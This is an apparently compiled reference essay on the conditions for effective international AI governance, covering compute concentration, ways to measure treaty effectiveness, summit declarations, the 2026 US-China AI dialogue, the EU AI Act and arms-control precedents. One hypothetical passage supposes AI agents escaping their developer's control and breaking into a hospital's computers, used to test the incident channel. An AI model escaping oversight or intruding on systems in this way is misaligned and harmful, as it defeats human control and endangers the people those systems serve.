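# Conditions for Effective Global Governance of AI

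## What would it mean for global AI governance to work?

Global AI governance is the set of rules, bodies and practices by which states jointly shape the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Because there is no world government, states that want to act on AI across borders have to agree among themselves, and each then has to carry out its part. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, include this in their definition, which describes cooperation among diverse interests "without a single sovereign authority". Here, an agreement is any commitment between states, binding or not, and a treaty is an agreement that binds them in international law. States have made many agreements on AI, but very few of these are treaties.

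### Which AI problems cross borders

A government can handle many of its concerns about AI at home. It can decide whether its police may use facial recognition, what a bank must tell a customer rejected by an algorithm, and whether a hospital may train a model on patient records. A neighbouring country can decide differently with little effect on anyone else. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats privacy, bias and the distribution of gains as mainly domestic issues.

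Accidents and misuse are harder to contain. A system that behaves in ways its developer did not intend can do damage wherever people run it, and the more capable it is, the more tempted people are to use it where mistakes could cause serious harm. If a model can help with dangerous chemicals or write code for attacking infrastructure, anyone who can connect to it or has a copy can use it for those purposes. Because both AI products and their harms cross borders, Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to protect people even in the country that imposes it.

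Competition can also discourage countries from regulating AI. Suppose two countries would both like their developers to spend six months testing each new system. If only one imposes the rule, its developers lose six months to their competitors in the other country. Each country therefore has a reason not to impose the rule, and both end up with less testing than they wanted. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already arguing from national competitiveness, and thought the pressure might grow as AI improved. Companies can also avoid strict rules by moving a project to a country with lighter ones. Sometimes they can do so without moving, because several international bodies write AI standards under overlapping mandates, and Roberts and colleagues observe that companies can "forum shop" among them.

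### Frontier AI, compute and the main actors

These problems are most severe in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Because the frontier changes as the technology advances, a rule tied to a fixed size or ability soon becomes outdated. Frontier systems need a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world total at 17.1 million, having grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of that total, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

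Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By its count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Any agreement that counts chips would start with an uncertain figure for China, because Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

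The companies that train the leading models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do not all own many chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, although their share is growing. A rule that bound only those developers would probably leave most AI compute uncovered for now.

Other states mostly depend on what these actors build. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarises the argument of Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University that countries outside the United States and China received a combined 18% of new compute, and that they are bringing AI into schools, hospitals and government offices with little say over how it is tested or regulated.

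Because of this concentration, Roberts and colleagues suggest that a deal between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, setting aside the question of legitimacy. They expect such a deal to be difficult, and they sort the obstacles into two kinds. First-order problems, as they call them, come from rivalry between states that have no higher authority over them. Each state doubts the others' intentions and doubts that anyone would enforce a promise. AI makes this worse because governments see it as a source of both economic and military advantage. When the United Nations Security Council first met on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that American export controls on chips undermined the prospects for cooperation.

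Second-order problems arise in the international institutions that should reduce such rivalry. More states now take part than when many of these institutions were designed, procedures have not kept up, and mandates overlap. Roberts and colleagues describe the result for AI as a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies and rules on one subject with no clear hierarchy among them. Some governments prioritize possible catastrophes from future systems, while others prioritize the harms that people already suffer. The three large powers also regulate in quite different styles.

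As part of this account, Roberts and colleagues argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that help states control nuclear material. That may be right for small models, but it looks doubtful now for frontier models, which depend on a single chip manufacturer. It is also hard to reconcile with their own remark about how few places have the capacity to develop AI.

### Outputs, outcomes and impact

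Political scientists have studied for decades whether international agreements work, mostly environmental ones, and their terms are useful for AI too. They call the rules and institutions that states set up around a problem a regime. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) distinguishes a regime's outputs, the regulations and administrative arrangements that put it into practice, from its outcomes, the changes in what the relevant actors do. Impact is a further step, a reduction in the problem itself, and good outputs and outcomes do not guarantee it. In one set of 37 cases that Young cites, half the regimes changed behaviour and 35% played a significant part in solving the problem. Here, an effective agreement is one that changes what states and companies do and thereby reduces the problem it was made to address.

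A rule can achieve its intended output and outcome without reducing the risk it was meant to address. Suppose forty states agree that no company may release a model trained with more than a set amount of compute until it has tested whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. All forty pass the necessary law within a year, which is the output. Companies that used to skip the test now run it and file the results, which is the outcome. But the rule does not require anyone to hold back a model that fails the test, and it covers only models above the threshold. Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Soon models below the threshold can do what the negotiators feared. Every company complies, but someone seeking help to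 make a biological weapon can find it as easily as they could without the rule.

The last comparison matters most. Researchers judge an agreement's impact against a "no-regime counterfactual", an estimate of what would have happened without it, because a before-and-after comparison confuses the agreement's effect with everything else that changed. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues also explain in *Intergovernmental Institutions* that states negotiate terms that suit them and then join the agreements that suit them. Their conduct will therefore match their obligations even if the agreement has done nothing. The states that push hardest for a treaty would probably have improved anyway, so improvement among important laggards is better evidence that the treaty worked. By the same reasoning, if governments whose companies already test their AI systems sign a testing agreement, continued testing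 is very weak evidence that the agreement had an effect.

Young gives a formula for the comparison:

$$E = \frac{AP - NR}{CO - NR}$$

Here $AP$ is actual performance, $NR$ is the result with no regime, and $CO$ is the "collective optimum", the best result the parties could have reached together. The score is 0 if the agreement made no difference and 1 if it reached the collective optimum. Suppose that when the forty states signed, three freely available models could give serious help with a biological weapon. Two years later, there would be ten such models with no agreement and two with the best possible agreement. The invented rule leaves ten, so its score is $(10-10)/(2-10) = 0$. A tighter rule that covers every model with the dangerous ability, regardless of its compute, and blocks release after a failed test might leave four, for a score of $(4-10)/(2-10) = 0.75$. In a before-and-after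 comparison, the tighter rule would have looked like a failure, because the count rose from three to four.

This mistake is easy to make with AI because the baseline rises so fast. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An agreement that held this growth to 1.5 times a year would have slowed it substantially, even though the computing power sold would still have risen.

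Nobody can observe $NR$ or $CO$. Young has objected that several stable outcomes may be possible without a regime, that using the least cooperative one as the baseline makes the regime look more effective than it is, and that people disagree about what counts as optimal. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, defend the method. They accept that there may be several stable outcomes, but reply that the least cooperative one need not be the most likely. They also describe an older practice of scoring separately whether the regime mattered and whether the problem is solved. That seems safer for AI, because an agreement could matter a good deal and still leave most of a danger in place. Where the danger is a catastrophe that has not happened, any single score will rest largely on judgement.

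### Why the easiest agreements may change least

An agreement is feasible if the states it needs would be willing to join. A feasible agreement may still be ineffective, and making an agreement more effective can make it less feasible. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter then worked with the agency to implement it. A worldwide cap on training AI systems might change far more if states kept to it, but some would refuse to sign, in large part because it would change so much.

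A record of near-perfect compliance with treaties may mean only that states promised little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the classic argument for this. It defines the depth of an agreement, for practical purposes, as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show why compliance can mislead, it describes a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals matter. She counts mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in another that has cut none. The orchestras make equally few, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that an orchestra short of practice picks easier pieces, much as states pick treaties that require little change.

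Downs and colleagues support this account with a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from keeping the agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures are specific to the model, but the pattern explains why shallow agreements are easy to reach, since states have little to gain by breaking them.

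Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, report that in a database of 23 environmental regimes, the shallowness of commitments does not explain the pattern of compliance. Incentives, institutional design, the rule of law and legitimacy explain it better. This is evidence against the idea that states comply only when a treaty demands little. But compliance does not prove that a regime is effective, and the same database shows regimes attaining their stated goals more often than solving the underlying problems. Mitchell and colleagues note that a more ambitious treaty may deter some states from joining but lead those that do join to change their behaviour more. Negotiators may also have to choose between a binding text with weak provisions and an informal one with stronger provisions, as Kalfagianni and Young (2022) note in *The politics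 of multilateral environmental agreements*.

### Conditions and levels of ambition

People often use "conditions" for governance to mean different things. A necessary condition is one an agreement fails without. A sufficient condition would secure success by itself, though it is hard to think of any in international politics. A helpful condition only improves the odds. According to Young's review, environmental regimes can succeed without the active participation of a single dominant power, so that condition is helpful at most, while a coalition of influential states willing to lead does seem important. Scientific agreement also seems to help, but it need not be complete. Mitchell and colleagues cite a comparison in which shared knowledge accompanied effective regimes more often than any other factor, yet governments negotiated successfully on the ozone layer before scientists had resolved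 all their doubts.

The necessary conditions also depend on how much an agreement requires. This reference separates three levels of ambition: exchange, common rules and limits. These categories are its own, though the list of governance functions in Ho and colleagues covers similar ground, from building consensus through setting standards to controlling inputs such as compute.

Exchange means sharing information. Two governments' AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced systems, might tell each other whenever a test finds that a model can break into a well-defended network. No company has to change its plans, and a government gains little by withholding information. Common rules hold AI to shared standards. Every party might, for example, require the same tests before release and block any model that fails. These rules impose costs on companies, and a government that doesn't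 enforce them gives its own firms an advantage. Limits restrict how far or how fast anyone develops AI, for instance by capping the compute used to train a single system. A party that secretly broke such a cap might gain a lead that the others could not close, so each would want strong evidence that the others were complying before it limited its own development.

Seven conditions recur in arguments about whether agreements at any of these levels could succeed. The states concerned need a shared interest in the result. They need an acceptable way to verify one another's compliance without giving away their secrets. The agreement has to survive changes in the technology. It needs the participation of the states that matter and some means of enforcement to keep them in. Governments need support at home, including from the companies they would have to regulate. Suitable institutions have to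 exist, or states have to build them. Finally, the timing has to be right, because states may be ready to act only after a crisis, when some of the options may be gone.

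## What have states agreed on AI so far?

By December 2026, states had created many ways to exchange information about AI and written a few common rules, but they had not agreed to limit how far or how fast anyone develops it.

### Exchange among many states

Britain hosted the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. They acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to study the risks together. In Seoul in May 2024, more than twenty governments, but not China's, agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a general statement with no such thresholds. Roughly 60 countries signed it, including China, but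 the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 ended with another voluntary declaration. Nobody checks whether governments follow these texts, and a government that ignores one faces no penalty.

Several governments also set up AI safety institutes, and in November 2024 ten of these bodies formed a network. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. Members test the same models and compare results, which helps them see where their methods produce different answers. No member has to share its findings or act on another's.

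The network's members can exchange only information that they can obtain and are allowed to share. The American member is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on US-China talks, describes it as the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. But companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, and it cannot block a model's release. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its test reports while the government implemented a new executive order.

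The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year, without prescribing policy. The dialogue lets governments compare their approaches, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a developer or bind a state. American support is also doubtful, since Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

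### Groupings around China and the United States

China says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, and that it is also willing to keep talking to the United States. A foreign ministry spokesperson said this on 28 September 2026, when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be a sufficient framework, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

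China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang called for it at an annual conference in July 2025. At the conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). Those countries may gain technology and a say in the rules. But any such group without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI compute.

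The United States has organised its partners around the supply of chips and data centres. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, and Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. Asia Society says the initiative is meant to strengthen the supply chain for American AI data centres. According to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), the United States and eight partners agreed in November 2026 to do more to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The article is a one-sentence summary of a Financial Times report, and it does not name the partners or mention any duties or penalties.

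The reported aim of both American groupings is to protect their members' technology and supplies from a rival. Neither appears to require members to make their AI safer. They could help enforce later agreements, because countries that control the supply of chips could withhold chips from a state that broke the rules.

### The talks between the United States and China

US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

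The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the talks being run by diplomats and White House security staff rather than by institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. That may be part of the explanation, but a new administration that valued the talks could have sent different people.

Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed to launch talks between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but Asia Society found that the US had issued no matching statement. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), presented the summit as a success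 for American workers, farmers and industry.

The US-China dialogue on AI grew out of trade negotiations, and its first session took place within them, in Washington in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry disclosed the session on 24 September, in a briefing on the latest trade round. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the trade negotiations for the United States. The link to trade gives the AI talks a regular schedule and a senior official close to the president, but it also puts them next to disputes over tariffs and chips, so trouble in one could easily spread to the other.

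Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Within hours the two governments began to publish lists of what they had settled. The American one is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). On AI they are nearly identical:

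| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
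| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American wording should not narrow the subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government did not use it in its own text. The difference over dates is also small, although an October meeting would have fit only the American version.

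The omissions from the two texts are more important. Suppose that AI agents running in a Chinese data centre escape their developer's control and break into an American hospital's computers, and the developer notices first. The published terms do not oblige China to warn the United States, set a deadline for doing so, or establish whether the break-in is serious enough to count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

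Some people in China wanted the November talks to fill these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and set out a possible agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published after the September summit. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do about a party that failed to report. The last item would add a consequence for breach, which the September texts lack. Neither government had adopted this agenda.

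Bessent described a more modest plan in New York on 10 November. He expected the US and China to share testing methods and to have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

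Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not list this among the points on which the two sides agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set minimum guardrails, but did not specify what those would be.

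The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific understanding, on military decisions. According to the Reuters report of the interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He later said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These would be different promises. If a general orders an attack and AI-guided drones then choose their own targets, the attack complies with the second but probably breaks the first.

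There appears to be no agreed text to settle which version the presidents meant, and neither government seems to have published the understanding in writing. China's official account does not mention military decisions, so for now the understanding rests on one American official's spoken account. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that both governments have also left open how it would work in practice.

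It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue's November session took place. On 24 November, five days after the presidents' meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a session or any result. Officials may have met without announcing it, since the September session became public only through a briefing on trade. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

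### Common rules

The main treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among those that signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Signing does not bind a state to carry out the treaty. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council, and none ratified it in the first year.

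States that ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI must make sure that their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they can either apply the treaty's principles or choose other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence. Each party has to set up its own oversight and report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining. The conference cannot inspect or fine anyone, and parties are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A government could meet these duties without changing much about how its companies train frontier models.

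The European Union's AI Act is far stricter. It is a law rather than a treaty, but 27 states made it and it binds all of them. Companies from elsewhere must also follow it if they offer their models in the EU. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information from a company, evaluate its model and order it to withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

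The EU could pass the AI Act because its members had already spent decades giving common institutions the power to make and enforce law, for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States and China share no such institutions. The Act is good evidence that states can enforce common rules on AI once they share a regulator and courts, but weak evidence that rivals without either could.

Countries that lack such institutions do very little to check on one another. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI governance, sorted international initiatives by function in *Global Governance of AI*, compiled before the UN panel began work. It found none that dealt with emergency response or compliance mechanisms (ways to verify and enforce commitments). The US-China incident channel could become a first step on emergencies if the two governments make it work. It would do little for compliance,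 because each side would learn only what the other chose to report.

### Limits

The reported understanding on military decisions is the closest the United States and China have come to agreeing on a limit since Lima. Like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, it would restrict how governments use AI but not what they build. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it, and in the same interview argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

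American export controls restrict Chinese AI development, but the United States imposed them by itself. China has not accepted them, and they do not limit American developers. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict access further, including to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

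Companies made the only promise to hold back development that came out of the summits. At Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. The pledge gives governments no power to stop a company that sets its thresholds too high.

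## When have international agreements worked?

Most AI agreements are too new or too vague for anyone to measure their effects, so the evidence on what makes agreements work comes from other areas, such as trade, pollution and weapons. Researchers know the most about trade agreements and much less about security treaties, but an agreement to limit AI would probably be more like a security treaty.

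### What the statistics show

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman of York University in Toronto and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail to combine, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the team analysed 53 treaties.

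In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their goals. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The paper pools results in these six policy areas from studies that measured things as different as trade, child labour and pollution. To make the results comparable, it converts each one into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty).

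A Z-statistic does not measure how much good a treaty did. Suppose researchers estimate that one treaty cut emissions by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, and that another cut them by 20%, with a standard error of 10 points. The first gets a Z of 4 and the second a Z of 2, although the second treaty probably did far more. A treaty may also have had an effect even if researchers could not measure one. The environmental cases that Young cites, which researchers judged one by one, gave a more favourable picture. Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater are closer to Hoffman's view. After UN talks on plastics collapsed in August 2025, they argued that most environmental treaties have not been effective, as summarised in Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

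Hoffman's team also compared four features of treaties: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures and enforcement (sanctions such as fines or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties on other subjects are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

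That is a strong conclusion to draw from very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the finding seems to depend on two environmental treaties. None of the security treaties had enforcement mechanisms, so the comparison cannot show whether enforcement would have improved them. The study also left out bilateral treaties, such as the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. A future AI treaty between Washington and Beijing would fall into the same excluded category.

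Another difficulty is that governments choose which treaties to join. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had some of the worst results in the study, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit, expecting few consequences if they ignored it. This choice also makes the results on timing hard to interpret. The studies found the largest effects around signing, much smaller ones after ratification, and none after treaties came into force. Hoffman and Poirier think this may show that negotiation itself changes how governments behave. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign after deciding to change.

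The team did at least plan its main comparisons in advance, setting out tests by policy area, enforcement and number of parties in its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. This makes it less likely that the team chose them because they gave striking results. The success of trade treaties may not extend to all economic agreements. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki combined 2,107 estimates of how agreements that protect foreign investors affect investment, and found an effect so small that they treat it as zero. They acknowledge that current methods may be too imprecise to detect a real effect.

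### Why rivals sometimes cooperate

An older theory helps explain why trade might be different. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argue that states without a common government cooperate more easily when they share interests, expect to deal with each other again, and are few in number.

A simple example shows why future dealings matter. Two rivals agree to hold back, and each gains 3 a year while both comply. If one cheats, it gains 5 that year, but the other then stops cooperating and both gain only 1 a year afterwards. Let $w$ be the chance, each year, that they will still be dealing with each other the next. Keeping the agreement is worth $3/(1-w)$ in total, and cheating is worth $5 + w/(1-w)$. Keeping it is therefore at least as good as cheating when $w$ is one half or more. When $w$ is lower, the immediate gain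 from cheating is larger than the expected loss from ending cooperation.

Trade fits these conditions well. If a government raises its tariff on steel, foreign steelmakers notice quickly, and their own government can raise a tariff in return. Both governments expect to trade for decades. This may be why trade treaties worked even without formal penalties. Human rights treaties can't be enforced this way, because a government cannot usefully respond to torture in another country by torturing its own citizens.

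When an agreement has more parties, it is harder to find out who cheated and to punish them, and each government would rather leave the punishing to others. This is consistent with Poirier's remark that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better. But small groups and economic organisations may also have dealt with easier subjects, so the number of parties may explain only part of the difference.

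Axelrod and Keohane add that governments act on their beliefs about each other, which may be wrong. An agreement can collapse if one state wrongly concludes that its rival has cheated.

### Whether compliance needs punishment

Scholars disagree about how much penalties matter. Downs and colleagues argued that states often comply because their treaties require so little. They were responding to what they call the managerial school, whose leading members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, hold that governments usually intend to keep their treaties. In this view, governments usually fail because the rules are unclear, they lack money or staff, or economic and social changes are beyond their control. Members of the school therefore recommend better ways to settle disputes, practical help and more transparency. They also doubt that punishment works, because it is costly to impose, mostly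 available to strong states against weak ones, and likely to damage later cooperation.

Downs and colleagues reply that when states do make deeper agreements, they add enforcement. Under the world's first general trade agreement, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. In the 1990s, governments agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where rulings and retaliation would go ahead unless every member agreed to stop them. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the larger cuts without this stronger enforcement. Their explanation is plausible, but it covers only one case, and enforcement has since weakened. In 2019 the United States stopped the WTO's appeals body from working by blocking the appointment of new judges.

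Governments could break an AI agreement either because they are unable to comply or because they choose not to. A government that agrees to test models but cannot hire anyone qualified to do it needs help. That help will not solve the problem if a government is hiding a large training project from the other parties.

### Five agreements and a failed proposal

Security agreements deserve a closer look because the statistics cover them poorly. They are rare, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute largely to the danger that inspections will reveal too much. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. They concluded that any international AI agreement will probably need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on compliance.

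This appears to conflict with Hoffman's finding that oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. But oversight in many human rights treaties consists mainly of a committee reading governments' reports about themselves, which is a much weaker check than inspecting a missile base. Verification could also be necessary but achieve nothing unless someone acts on the results.

| Agreement | Shared interest | Cost of restraint | Ease of checking | Penalty | Result |
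|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Avoiding a costly naval race | High | Easy for numbers of ships, hard for weight | Only that rivals might build again | Held back battleships until Japan left |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Strong, since ozone loss harms everyone | Fairly low once substitutes existed | Good | Trade restrictions | Nearly complete phase-out |
| START treaties, 1991–2026 | Limiting nuclear danger and cost | Moderate | Good while inspections lasted | Only that the other side might withdraw | Deep cuts, then expiry |
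| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Moderate | Low for some, high for others | Very poor | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Partial | High for Iran | Good at declared sites | Return of sanctions on Iran | Worked briefly, then collapsed |

In the **Washington Naval Treaty**, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap battleships and stop building most new ones for ten years. Japan could keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States kept. The limits restrained battleship building, but the navies started competing in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Governments also cheated. Downs and colleagues cite Japanese and Italian cruisers that were 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers that weighed nearly 36,000 tons when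 the limit was 33,000.

The American carriers partly support the managerial school, because the United States justified their extra weight with a disputed clause on protection against air and submarine attack. The cruisers are harder to excuse. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship *Yamato*, but it is a poor example. Japan used the treaty's exit clause in 1934 and began building the ship in 1937, after the treaty's limits had lapsed.

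Large data centres, like battleships, are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. A foreign government could probably count data centres more easily than it could tell what was happening inside them. But unlike battleships, they also serve civilian customers, and better software could greatly increase their capabilities without new hardware.

The **Montreal Protocol** is a treaty that controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, gave poorer countries more time and created a fund to help them. Members have now eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

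Downs and colleagues thought the original protocol was shallow, citing Scott Barrett, an economist who studies why states join treaties, and noting that most of the early cuts came before ratification. That criticism fits the first version better than the later ones, which required much more of many more countries. The managerial school can also point to Russia, which missed its deadline in the 1990s for lack of money and closed its CFC factories after donors paid for the work. But other members restricted Russia's exports of these chemicals at the same time, so the case doesn't show that aid alone would have been enough.

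Like frontier AI, CFCs came from a small number of private producers and had great civilian value. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while no known substitute for advanced AI gives users the same abilities without the danger. Compliance was also easier to check because scientists could sample the air for CFCs, whereas a model trained in secret leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists detected unexpected new emissions of one CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then took action.

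**START and New START.** The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, went much further than earlier agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. A 1972 agreement had frozen the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. A 1979 treaty that was never ratified would have let each side's total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, according to Downs and colleagues. START cut warheads by about 40% and the missiles and bombers that carry them by about 30%.

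The cuts under START seem to contradict the argument that deep agreements need strong penalties, because the treaty had no penalty beyond the threat that the other side would leave. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty. That doubt is reasonable, and it makes START weak evidence for either side.

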